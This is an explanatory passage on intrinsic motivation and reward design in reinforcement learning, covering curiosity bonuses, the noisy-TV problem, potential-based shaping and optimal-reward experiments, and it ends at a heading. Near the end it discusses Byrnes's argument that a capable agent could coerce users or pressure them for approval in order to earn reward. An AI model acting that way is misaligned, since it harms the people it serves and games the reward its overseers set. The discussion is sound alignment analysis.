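In *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) give the best-known classification of intrinsic motivation methods, based on how the reward is calculated. The survey *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* describes two of their classes. In *knowledge-based* methods, the reward depends on how well the system can model its surroundings. A robot might earn reward when its predictions are wrong, or when they improve. In *competence-based* methods, the reward depends on how well the system can achieve goals. According to *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, competence-based programs typically estimate their probability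 of success at each goal and produce high motivation either when that probability is low or while it is rising.

Researchers disagree about which of these is closer to the purpose of curiosity. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who built some of the first curious programs in the early 1990s, holds that curiosity is for building a better model of the world, and that control is a by-product. Barto thinks prediction is useful only because it helps with control. People can't control the weather, for example, but they predict it so that they can take an umbrella or cancel a picnic. He therefore thinks a curious machine should collect skills and needs only the limited models those skills require. The disagreement affects what one builds, because a robot that can perfectly predict a juggler's movements still can't juggle. Barto leaves the dispute open.

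### How a program computes a curiosity bonus

Most systems add the two kinds of reward together, so that the agent receives

r = rᵉ + β rⁱ

where rᵉ is the extrinsic reward, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward, and β is a weight that the designer sets. The learning rule is the usual one. It works on the total and can't tell which part came from where.

The simplest intrinsic reward is a *count bonus*. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, a common form is

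rⁱ = 1/√N(s)

which gives 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Some versions start the count afresh in each episode. Counting works well in a row of five cells, but a robot with a camera almost never gets exactly the same image twice, so nearly every state has a count of 1. Designers of such systems often measure instead how far the new image is from those in memory.

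A *prediction-error* bonus rewards surprise. The agent trains a model f that predicts the next observation o′ from the present observation o and action a, and the bonus is the size of the mistake:

rⁱ = ‖o′ − f(o, a)‖²

The double bars mean that the program squares the difference for each pixel or sensor reading and adds up the squares. As the model learns a part of the world, its errors there shrink, and the agent can earn more reward elsewhere.

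*Random network distillation*, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, gets at novelty by an odd route. The designer takes a neural network g, fills it with random weights and never trains it. A second network ĝ learns to reproduce g's output on whatever the agent observes. The bonus is the mismatch on the new observation:

rⁱ = ‖ĝ(o′) − g(o′)‖²

The outputs of g have no meaning, but ĝ can match them only on the kind of observation it has been trained on, so a large mismatch indicates that an observation is unfamiliar. The agent doesn't have to forecast anything, and each observation has one correct output because g never changes.

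*Learning progress* is the reduction in the model's error:

rⁱ = (error before the latest update) − (error after it)

This resembles the preference that Dember and Earl attributed to their rats. A learner makes no progress on something already familiar or far beyond its present ability.

### The noisy television

Suppose a robot's room contains a lever that always switches on a lamp, and a screen that turns black or white at random. The robot's model predicts a number between 0 and 1 for each, starting at 0.5. With practice, its prediction for the lamp rises to 0.8, then 0.9, then 1. For the screen, it can never do better than predicting 0.5, which is always off by 0.5.

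| Updates so far | Lamp: squared error | Lamp: progress | Screen: squared error | Screen: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0 |

A robot whose reward is its prediction error soon gets nothing from the lever and 0.25 from every glance at the screen, so it keeps watching the screen. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. The bonus was meant to reward the robot for seeking out uncertainty that experience can reduce (epistemic uncertainty), but it also rewards the robot for watching events that are random and that no experience can make predictable (aleatoric uncertainty).

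Random network distillation avoids part of this problem because it doesn't involve forecasting. If a screen showed only two pictures, ĝ would soon learn both and the bonus would vanish, but a screen that never repeated itself would supply unfamiliar inputs for much longer.

Learning progress gives the right answer in the table, but it is harder to measure in practice, because a real program gets one noisy error at a time. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, handle this with a second network that learns to predict the error the model would have made before its latest update. Their bonus, called learning progress monitoring, is this predicted error minus the model's current error. Both are on a logarithmic scale, so halving an error gives the same bonus whether the error was large or small. Hou, An and Du also prove that comparing the model with one earlier version can give a negative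 reward even when the model has learned something.

Hou and colleagues show that if the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from one step to the next, the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the *information gain*, which is how much the data have changed the model's beliefs about the world. With a further condition, the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. These results still allow one experience to earn a larger bonus than another while producing less information gain, so they don't establish the monotone relationship that Hou and colleagues describe.

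They put several kinds of television into standard test environments. In the simplest, an image of a handwritten 0 always led to the same image, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The new bonus fell to about zero for both transitions within roughly 150 training steps. An older method, which estimates the amount of randomness and subtracts it, took about 400 steps and gave the two transitions different bonuses in the meantime. A 2025 method that rewards distance from remembered states kept rewarding the random digits more.

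Another test used Mountain Car, in which the agent has to rock a car out of a valley. Hou and colleagues removed the ordinary rewards and measured how much of the space of positions and speeds each method visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced its sensor readings with random numbers.

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
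| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from remembered states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error on controllable features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The method in the bottom row, from 2017, was meant to resist noise by ignoring whatever the agent's actions don't affect. Here the agent's own action turned on the noise, which may be why the protection failed. Learning progress lost the least, but without noise, four of the six rival methods in the full comparison covered more ground than it did. Its lead over the second row in the noisy version is also uncertain, because each method had only five runs and the results for learning progress varied by about 15 percentage points.

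Results were similar in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. The distance method was slightly ahead without noise, reaching 1,276 places, while learning progress was ahead when one wall showed static (1,434) or when standing still brought up a random photograph (1,340). On Atari games, learning progress scored best in four of six conditions. One competing method did very well on the ordinary version of *Space Invaders* but scored nothing once the random photographs were added. Learning progress also began to score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare, within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation.

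These results make a good case for rewarding learning progress where noise is common, but they don't show that this reward leads an agent to everything worth learning. If a skill improves only after long practice, practicing it at first earns no more reward than watching the random screen.

### The playroom experiment

The agents in the tests above mostly had to explore. Whether intrinsic reward helps with a particular task is a separate question, and an early experiment had mixed results. Chentanez and colleagues built a simulated playroom, a 5-by-5 grid with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two coloured blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The agent has an eye, a hand and a marker that it can move. The monkey cries out only if the room is dark, the music is on and the bell rings. Since the agent can't tell the blocks apart in the dark, it has to turn on the light, find the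 blue block, start the music, turn off the light and kick the ball into the bell. The sequence takes 14 steps.

The agent could also learn *skills*. A skill, or "option", is a small policy of its own, together with a rule for where it can start and a rule for when it stops, such as "get the light on from wherever you are". The designers decided in advance that changes in light and sound were interesting. Whenever the agent first caused such a change, it began to learn a skill for causing it again, together with a model that predicted whether the skill would succeed. The intrinsic reward for an interesting event was

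rⁱ = τ [1 − P(event)]

where P is the probability that this model gave the event and τ is a weight. An unforeseen event earned τ, and an event the model expected with probability 0.9 earned a tenth of that.

The agent learned in a sensible order. It switched the light on and off many times until the reward for doing so had shrunk, then moved on to the music and finally the monkey. It learned the harder skills quickly once it could build on the easier ones. When Chentanez and colleagues gave an extrinsic reward for the monkey's cry, the agent with intrinsic reward produced the cry in far fewer steps than an agent with extrinsic reward alone. However, the faster agent had both the skills and the intrinsic reward, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them helped.

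A year later, Barto and Şimşek separated the effects of learned skills and intrinsic reward by running three agents. One had only the basic actions, one also learned skills, and one learned skills and received intrinsic reward. In the full playroom, they found that learning skills helped greatly but adding intrinsic reward brought no improvement. Weighting the intrinsic reward heavily slowed learning.

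The published curves come from a simpler version, in which turning on the music was the only interesting event and the only skill. They plot how many extrinsic rewards each agent collected per 10,000 steps, averaged over 50 runs. The agents with the skill did clearly better than the agent without it. Intrinsic reward added a little at best, and of the weights tested (1, 5 and 10), the larger ones gave worse results.

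Barto and Şimşek found two faults. The agent continued to value actions long after their intrinsic reward had gone, and the reward had little effect on choices made far from the event that produced it. They then tried paying for improvement in the skills themselves:

rⁱ = Σ [Pₜ(s′ | s, o) − Pₜ₋₁(s′ | s, o)]

The sum runs over every skill o, every state s where it can start, and every state s′ that counts as success. P is close to 1 when the skill gets from s to s′ reliably and fast, so the agent earns reward for getting better at a skill. This competence-based version of learning progress helped early in training. Later it distracted the agent, which was still collecting reward for small improvements when it could have been making the monkey cry.

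In their discussion, Barto and Şimşek say that the benefit of playing should be measured over many later tasks rather than by speed on a single one, and they expect some loss on the present task. This is reasonable and follows from their definition of intrinsic reward, but the playroom had only one extrinsic task, so the experiment couldn't confirm it.

Mirolli and colleagues got a more favourable result with a simulated robot that had an eye, an arm and a mouth. It had to learn several actions before it could combine them to reach a biological reward. In the more complex conditions, only the version with both kinds of reinforcement performed well. They argue that the two kinds serve different purposes. An unexpected event stops being rewarding once the robot can predict it, and by then the robot has learned a new action. Food continues to be rewarding, so the robot can learn from it which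 actions to use. They propose that this explains why dopamine neurons in animals respond to unexpected events as well as to rewards. The contrast with the playroom suggests that intrinsic reward helps when the route from basic movements to the goal is too long to find by luck, and when its effect fades in time.

### When a bonus replaces the goal

The playroom agent's distraction was temporary. A bonus that never fades can permanently change which behaviour is best. Suppose an agent can go to a goal now and receive a reward of 10, which ends the episode, or it can watch a noisy television that gives a bonus of 2 at every step. The discount factor is 0.9. Watching forever is worth

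2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20

which is twice as much as the goal. Watching for n steps and then going to the goal doesn't rescue it, since that is worth 20 − 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which increases with n. The longer the agent puts off the goal, the better it does, and the best policy is never to go. An agent that behaves this way has made no mistake about its reward. Adding the bonus gave it a different problem, and it has solved that one.

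Delaying the goal by one step reduces its value from 10 to 9, so the agent gains by staying whenever the next bonus is more than 1. If the designer multiplies the bonus by a weight β below 0.5, the television's bonus falls below 1 per step and the agent goes straight to the goal. But the right weight depends on the sizes of the goal reward and the bonus, and a designer who turns to curiosity because rewards are hard to find often knows neither. If the bonus instead halves at each step, from 2 to 1 to 0.5, the agent gains by watching once, is indifferent about watching a second time, and then leaves.

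### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

One form of extra reward provably has no such side effect. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999 under the name *potential-based shaping*. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, which may be a rough guess at how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

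The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back. Over three moves, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂ to s₃, the discounted extra reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). This leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). However many moves there are, all the middle terms cancel in the same way, like the sections of a folding telescope, and after T moves the total is

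γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends, the designer sets the potential of every final state to 0, and the first term disappears. If the episode never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards 0 and the term disappears too, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the extra reward adds up to −Φ(s₀).

That amount depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy is still best. The same holds from any later state s, where the value of each available action falls by the same Φ(s).

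To check this with the five-cell robot, let the potentials of cells 2, 3 and 4 be 1, 2 and 3, and let the two end cells have 0. Going from cell 3 straight to the charger earns extra rewards of 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 and 0 − 3 = −3, which come to 0.7 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2 after discounting. If the robot first goes left to cell 2 and then turns round, its extra rewards are −1.1, 0.8, 0.7 and −3, which also come to −2 after discounting. Shuttling between cells 3 and 4 forever gives the same total. When the designer simply added 1 for every move, shuttling earned a discounted total of 10 and the robot had no reason to charge. With potentials, the extra rewards give it no reason to prefer shuttling to charging.

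Most curiosity bonuses have no equivalent repayment. An agent that watches the television collects a bonus of 20, and one that goes directly to the goal collects none, although both started in the same state. A potential-based bonus would give both agents the same total, −Φ(s₀). Count bonuses and prediction errors are also never negative, and they depend on the agent's history as well as on the two states involved in a move. A small bonus, or one for places the agent has to pass through anyway, may still leave the best policy unchanged. But Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any fixed bonus outside the potential-based form changes the best policy in some environment, so the designer has to look at the particular case.

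Whether an added reward is safe in this sense doesn't depend on whether it is extrinsic or intrinsic. The potentials in the five-cell example were a hint about one task and did no harm, but the extra 1 for every move ruined that task, though it was also meant to help.

Barto and Şimşek suggest two precautions for bonuses without the guarantee. The designer can make the intrinsic reward fade over time, or can give the agent only intrinsic reward during a developmental period and only extrinsic reward once it is mature. Both eventually restore the original reward function, but the agent's learned values may take longer to adjust. In the playroom, the agent still favoured actions whose intrinsic reward had already disappeared.

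## Why give an agent a reward that differs from its designer's objective?

A reward that differs from the designer's objective can make up for an agent's limitations. An agent that learns slowly, observes little of its environment or plans only a few steps ahead may achieve more of that objective if it is rewarded for something else. A bonus that changes which policy is best can help such an agent, although the same kind of change can also ruin a task, as in the noisy television example.

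Animals are a precedent. Natural selection favours animals that leave many descendants, but animals find food, sex, warmth and play rewarding. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) discusses an explanation from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. Many people stay afraid of a snake even after they learn that it is harmless. People are bad at telling snakes apart, and testing a guess may be fatal, so a fear of all snakes makes up for poor judgement. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that an animal with a perfect understanding of the world would do better to aim directly at leaving descendants.

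### Two searches, one inside the other

Singh and colleagues turned this idea into a definition, the *optimal reward framework*. It contains two searches. The outer search tries out reward functions. The inner search is the ordinary learning that an agent does during its lifetime with one of them. The best reward function is

r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)], with M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

- A is the agent, including its learning rule and settings, and A(r) is that agent when it learns from reward function r.
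- R is the set of reward functions that the outer search may try.
- M is an environment, drawn at random from P, the range of environments in which the agent has to do well.
- h is the history of one lifetime, meaning everything that A(r) observes and does in M.
- F is the *fitness function*, which gives each lifetime a score.
- E is the average over environments and over chance events within a lifetime, and "arg max" picks the r with the highest average.

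To test a reward function, a program samples an environment, resets the agent's estimates, runs the agent for a whole lifetime and records its fitness. It repeats this many times and averages the results. The agent learns only from the reward r, while the outer search uses fitness to compare reward functions.

In nature, F would be reproductive success. Sorg applies the same framework to engineering, where F measures the designer's objective.

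The set R always includes a *fitness-based* reward function, which rewards the agent directly for whatever raises fitness. By definition, then, the best reward function in R can't do worse on average than the fitness-based one. Only experiments can show whether some other reward function does better.

### The Boxes experiment

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) first reported the best-known experiment of this kind. An agent lives in a 6-by-6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Two boxes stay in two of the four corners for the agent's whole life, which makes six possible environments.

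The agent can move, open a box or eat. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the food escapes unless the agent eats it during that step. The box is then fully open, and it closes with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent is satiated for one step after a meal and hungry the rest of the time. Fitness is the number of meals.

The agent used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99. The reward could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, but not on the agent's location, so it could not reward the agent for moving closer to a box. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, used the step size and rate of random moves that worked best for each, and averaged the results over 200 sampled environments. A lifetime lasted 10,000 steps in the "constant" condition and 20,000 in the "step" condition, where the boxes contained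 no food for the first half.

The search found these rewards:

| Agent's situation | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
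| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Only a meal raises fitness, and a meal puts the agent in one of the top two rows. But a box is half-open only when the agent has just opened it, so the third and fourth rows are in effect a reward for opening boxes. In the constant condition, the best reward function gives 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box. In the step condition it gives −0.01, which is 0.04 more than the −0.05 it gives in any other situation where the agent is hungry.

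The difference matters most while the boxes are empty. The fitness-based reward function then gives −0.01 whatever the agent does. Under the best reward function, an agent that never opens a box has a return of −0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = −5, and opening boxes raises the return. The agent therefore spends the first half of its life opening empty boxes and learning how to reach them. When the food arrives, it immediately eats at close to its full rate, while the agent with the fitness-based reward still has to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

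The top two rows also affect the agent's behavior. The best reward function gives more for a meal when both boxes are open, and the agent learned to run back and forth, eating from each in turn. This is better than waiting at one box, because a box takes ten steps on average to close and the walk between boxes is usually shorter. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

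The small negative rewards also make the agent explore, because its initial estimates are too high. This side effect could be mistaken for a benefit of play. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. When an action earns −0.01, its estimate drops to −0.001, so every untried action looks better and the agent soon tries them all. A reward function that gives 0 for being hungry has no such effect, and the best reward function of that sort did far worse than the others.

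The fitness-based reward functions in the table had the same advantage, since the search could give hunger any negative value. They were still less successful than the best reward function, so the remaining gap probably comes from distinguishing the states of the boxes and not from optimism alone.

The 2009 paper also describes a world with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness depended only on eating, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of 3,240 reward functions, every one that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04 per step. With much larger penalties, the agent drank so often that it ate too little.

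### A forager that forgets where it has looked

In the Boxes experiment, a longer life would have helped the fitness-based agent, because Q-learning would eventually have found good behaviour. Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment in which more time would not help. A simulated bird lives in a 3-by-3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on it. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors.

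This agent learns a model of its world by counting what follows each action, and plans as far ahead as it needs to. But the model treats what the bird sees now as a complete description of the situation, with no record of which corridors the bird has already checked. The candidate reward functions had the form

r = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second term gives 0 for an immediate repeat, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. Unlike a count bonus, it recovers if the bird stays away for a while.

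| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it usually got stuck, because its model predicted food where it had found food before, although the next worm was always somewhere else. Moving at random was over fifty times better. The best reward function weighted the recency term nearly seven times as heavily as eating, and with it the bird ate almost 400 times as many worms as it did when rewarded only for eating. Its model was still faulty, but the recency term kept it moving from corridor to corridor.

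Potential-based shaping could not have kept the bird from getting stuck, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. For a bird that plans to the end with this model, the best policy under the fitness-based reward is the one that gets stuck. Shaping also works like a set of starting estimates that later learning replaces, but this bird has to keep exploring all its life.

### Is the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic only one of degree?

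Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree, according to how directly the rewarded activity contributes to evolutionary success. Sex contributes more directly than childhood play, but even sex doesn't guarantee descendants. The same outer search produced rewards for eating, drinking, opening boxes and exploring, so the origin of curiosity needs no separate explanation.

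The experiments support that claim about origins. They are weaker evidence that nothing else distinguishes the two kinds of reward, because the search could combine only the features the researchers gave it. It could not have produced a reward for curiosity in the Boxes world, because no candidate reward function there had access to the agent's history.

The examples also suggest that directness differs from generality, the basis of Barto and Şimşek's earlier definition. Opening a box contributes to fitness only indirectly, so rewarding it counts as fairly intrinsic on the new view. But "0.1 for a half-open box" is useless in a world without boxes, so it is extrinsic by the earlier definition. The reward for avoiding thirst is similar. The bird's recency term is both indirect and general, since it would work in any grid and compares the present with the past regardless of what anything means.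 There may well be a continuum from direct to indirect, but we can't infer from a reward's place on it how many tasks the reward is good for.

How direct a reward is also depends on how one defines fitness. In the Boxes world, eating is the most direct reward because the researchers defined fitness as the number of meals. If they had defined it as the number of offspring, eating would have been only a means to fitness.

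### Why only limited agents benefit

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, explain that a reward different from the designer's objective can help only if the agent's memory, computation or ability to learn is limited. Without such limits, an agent whose reward is the designer's objective does, by definition, as well on that objective as any agent could, so no other reward can improve its performance.

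For example, a robot starts in cell 0, at the dead end of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 5, and the goal is in cell 5. The robot knows the map but can plan only two moves ahead. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, every plan it can make from cells 0, 1 or 2 scores 0, so it chooses at random. On average it takes 12 moves to reach cell 3. From there its plans can reach the goal, so it needs two more moves, for a total of 14.

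Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for entering a cell for the first time. From cell 0, two moves right earn 0.1 each and moving left earns nothing, so the robot goes right. The same happens at cells 1 and 2, and the robot reaches the goal in five moves. A robot that could plan five moves ahead would go straight to the goal without the bonus.

Sorg and colleagues tested this idea in the bird's corridors, but with the worm visible and never more than eight steps away. They looked for the best reward function at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird moved at random whatever its reward, so no reward function helped. From depth 8 upwards, the designer's objective was the best reward. At depths 1 to 7, a different reward helped a great deal, and in some cases the bird did as well as one that used the designer's objective and planned two steps further.

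Other agents had a faulty picture of the world. In the Dark Room world, the agent couldn't tell apart two neighbouring cells in the middle of its route. With food as its only reward, it kept going into the dark room and coming out on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. In the Windy world, a fan blew the agent away from the worm, and its model could not represent the connection between the wind and the worm's position. Here the reward functions could include a penalty for places where the agent's predictions had been wrong, and a bonus for actions it had rarely tried. The table gives the worms eaten per step, with results from the forgetful bird in the top row:

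| World | Random moves | Designer's objective as reward | Best separate reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark Room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Windy | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

In the top row, the comparison agent remembers which corridors it has checked. The separate reward gets the forgetful bird about two-thirds of the way to that agent's result, so it is only a partial substitute for memory. In the other two worlds, the comparison agent is the best one that goes around the difficult spot. With the penalty for bad predictions, the agent learns to go around it too and performs almost as well.

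The best reward function for the Dark Room also worked well in the Windy world, and vice versa. This is encouraging, because a reward tied to a weakness of the agent could be useful wherever that weakness matters. But both worlds were small, and the researchers built them to expose that weakness.

### When the best reward reverses the designer's preferences

A separate reward may even rank outcomes in the opposite order from the designer's objective. Sorg shows this with a Q-learning agent in a 6-by-6 grid that has worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer's objective gives 0.04 for eating a worm and 1 for eating a fish. Eating worms is easy to learn, but to catch a fish, the agent has to pick up a worm, carry it across the grid without eating it and use it as bait.

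Sorg looked for the best reward function for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps. The results changed with the length of life:

- Up to about 12,000 steps, the agent doesn't have time to learn to fish. The best reward function gives a little for worms and nothing for fish.
- Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but wouldn't have enough time left to profit. The best reward function gives a large reward for worms and a large penalty for fish.
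- From 26,000 steps, fishing is worthwhile. The best reward function gives a large reward for fish and a large penalty for worms, so that the agent doesn't eat its bait.

With the designer's objective as its reward, the agent needed a lifetime of about 40,000 steps to switch to fishing. Sorg had controlled for optimism by adding whichever constant worked best to the objective, so optimism doesn't explain the difference.

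The designer valued a fish at 25 times a worm, but the reward function of the agent with 20,000 steps to live favoured worms and penalized fish. Somebody who inspected only that function would wrongly conclude that the designer liked worms and hated fish. The penalty reflects a judgement about what this agent can learn in time. When agents made random moves more often, they were more likely to eat the bait on the way, and the change to fishing came at an even longer lifetime.

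These results appear to conflict with Sutton and Barto's advice that a reward should specify what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues still call this good advice for anyone who writes a reward function by hand. Sorg mentions a simulated bicycle whose designers gave it a small reward for riding towards its destination. Without a matching penalty for riding away, it rode in circles. A search like the one in the Boxes experiment would reject such a reward, because the search judges each candidate by what the agent finally achieves. This protects the designer only in the environments that the search includes.

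### Learning the reward function

Trying 54,000 reward functions one by one is possible in a small grid, but not when the reward function is a neural network with thousands of adjustable parameters. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the exhaustive search with gradient steps, small changes in the direction that most improves the result.

Their reward function is a neural network that takes in the agent's whole history, across all its episodes. They call its output "intrinsic", even though it may be specific to a task, and reserve "extrinsic" for the reward that defines the task. Training goes as follows:

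1. Draw a task and start a new agent with a random policy.
2. Let the agent act, and update its policy from the learned reward alone.
3. Work out how a small change in the reward network would have changed those policy updates, and how the changed policy would have affected the extrinsic reward collected over the whole lifetime.
4. Adjust the reward network in the direction that increases this lifetime total, and let the agent continue.

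Tracing the effect through thousands of policy updates would take too much computation. The method therefore traces it through a limited number of updates and uses a second network to estimate the extrinsic reward still to come.

In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a set of rooms. The goal stayed in one place for an agent's lifetime of 200 episodes, then moved for the next agent. The learned reward encouraged each new agent to visit unexplored places until it found the goal, and then to go straight back there in later episodes. Agents learned more slowly with only the extrinsic reward, or with an ordinary count-based bonus, which continues to reward exploration after the goal has been found.

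The comparison gives the learned reward an advantage, because it carried over information from earlier lifetimes, including the fact that there was only one goal, while the other methods started afresh each time. The comparison still shows that training can produce a curiosity that stops when there is nothing left to find, without a designer choosing its weight or schedule.

Zheng and colleagues also found that a learned reward function could train new kinds of agent and still worked when the effects of actions changed, whereas policies copied from earlier agents transferred poorly. A policy contains instructions such as "press left here", which fail if the controls change. A reward for reaching unexplored places remains useful, although the new agent needs time to learn how to earn it.

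### Who should write the reward for a capable agent?

David Silver, one of Zheng's co-authors, later took up the same question for much more powerful systems. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from their own experience instead of human data. They propose that these agents' rewards should come from measurable consequences in the world, with users guiding which consequences count.

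If a user wants to get fitter, the system might build a reward from heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and revise the formula whenever the user is dissatisfied. This resembles the optimal reward framework, with the user's satisfaction as F and the formula as r.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts the prediction that powerful AI will learn mainly by reinforcement, but strongly disagrees that it will be straightforward to make such systems follow instructions or care about people. An agent rewarded for a user's fitness could score well by forcing the user to exercise. Making the user's approval part of the reward doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could then earn reward by pressuring the user to approve.

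One reply is that an agent in training is too weak to coerce anyone without being noticed. Its users would give it a low reward, and it would learn not to try. Byrnes agrees that developers can correct many faults this way, and he expects the resulting products to be profitable. In his example, an owner gives an AI $100,000 and promises it a reward if it makes $1 billion and then passes a year of checks for illegal conduct. The AI might do the job well just to get the reward, without caring about anything else its owner values. A low reward also comes too late if the AI has already done something irreversible.

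The Boxes experiment had two safeguards that a company deploying agents lacks. The agent could not influence how the researchers counted its meals, whereas an agent that deals with users can influence their satisfaction. A bad reward function also wasted only a simulated lifetime, but a company can't release thousands of powerful agents and keep the reward function that turns out best.

Byrnes has called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions. Sorg's results suggest that this field would need both developers and users. Users can judge whether an outcome is good, but they rarely know how far ahead an agent plans or what its model leaves out, and a good reward separate from the designer's objective depends on those details.

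Sorg assumes throughout that designers know what they want, and sets aside the problem of finding out. He gives the example of a car that is rewarded for arriving and penalized for crashing, and drives along the hard shoulder because nobody thought to forbid it. A more capable agent doesn't make this problem easier, because the benefit of a separate reward disappears along with the agent's limits. The designer then has to state the objective itself, which in the Boxes world was the number of meals.

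## Can every goal be written as a reward?

Some goals can't be written as a sum of rewards unless the designer also changes what counts as the state. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, from 2004, is the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is well thought of as maximizing the sum of rewards, averaged over chance events, where the reward is a single number received at each step. That number need not be a feeling. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* describes a 2023 discussion in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas treated pleasure and pain as signals of reward, not as reward itself.

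The separation between agent and reward function depends on this hypothesis, because the reward function is supposed to supply the whole goal. If no reward function can express a goal, part of that goal has to be specified elsewhere, such as in the description of the state or in a limit on what the agent may do. Someone who read only the reward function would then miss part of what the system is meant to want.

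### A goal that no reward expresses

A robot shuttles between an east room and a west room, and shows a red or a green light in each. The lights don't affect its movement. The designer wants the same colour in both rooms and doesn't mind which. The state is the room the robot is in, and the reward depends only on that room and the colour shown there. A reward like this, which depends only on the latest step, is called a *Markov reward*.

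Of the robot's four possible policies, red-red (RR) and green-green (GG) are acceptable, while red-green (RG) and green-red (GR) are not. The first letter stands for the colour in the east room.

Let e be the number of visits to the east room, with later visits discounted, and let w be the same for the west room. If the robot starts in the east and the discount factor is 0.9, e is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, and w is about 4.74. Both numbers are the same under every policy, because the lights don't affect movement. If E and W are the rewards for showing a colour in the east and the west, the four policies are worth

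V(RR) = e·E(red) + w·W(red)
V(GG) = e·E(green) + w·W(green)
V(RG) = e·E(red) + w·W(green)
V(GR) = e·E(green) + w·W(red)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

V(RR) + V(GG) = V(RG) + V(GR)

If both acceptable policies were worth more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. But the two sides are always equal, so no Markov reward ranks the policies that way. If a reward makes RR and GG equally good, and at least as good as the other two policies, then all four are equally good.

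The designer could settle for a reward of 1 for every red light. RR would then earn 10 and GG would earn 0, and the robot would learn to show matching lights. But if the red bulb in the east room fails, the robot can earn 0 by showing green in both rooms or 4.74 by showing green in the east and red in the west. It will choose the mismatch. The reward led the robot to match the lights when both red bulbs worked, but it didn't express the goal of matching them.

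### How common are such goals?

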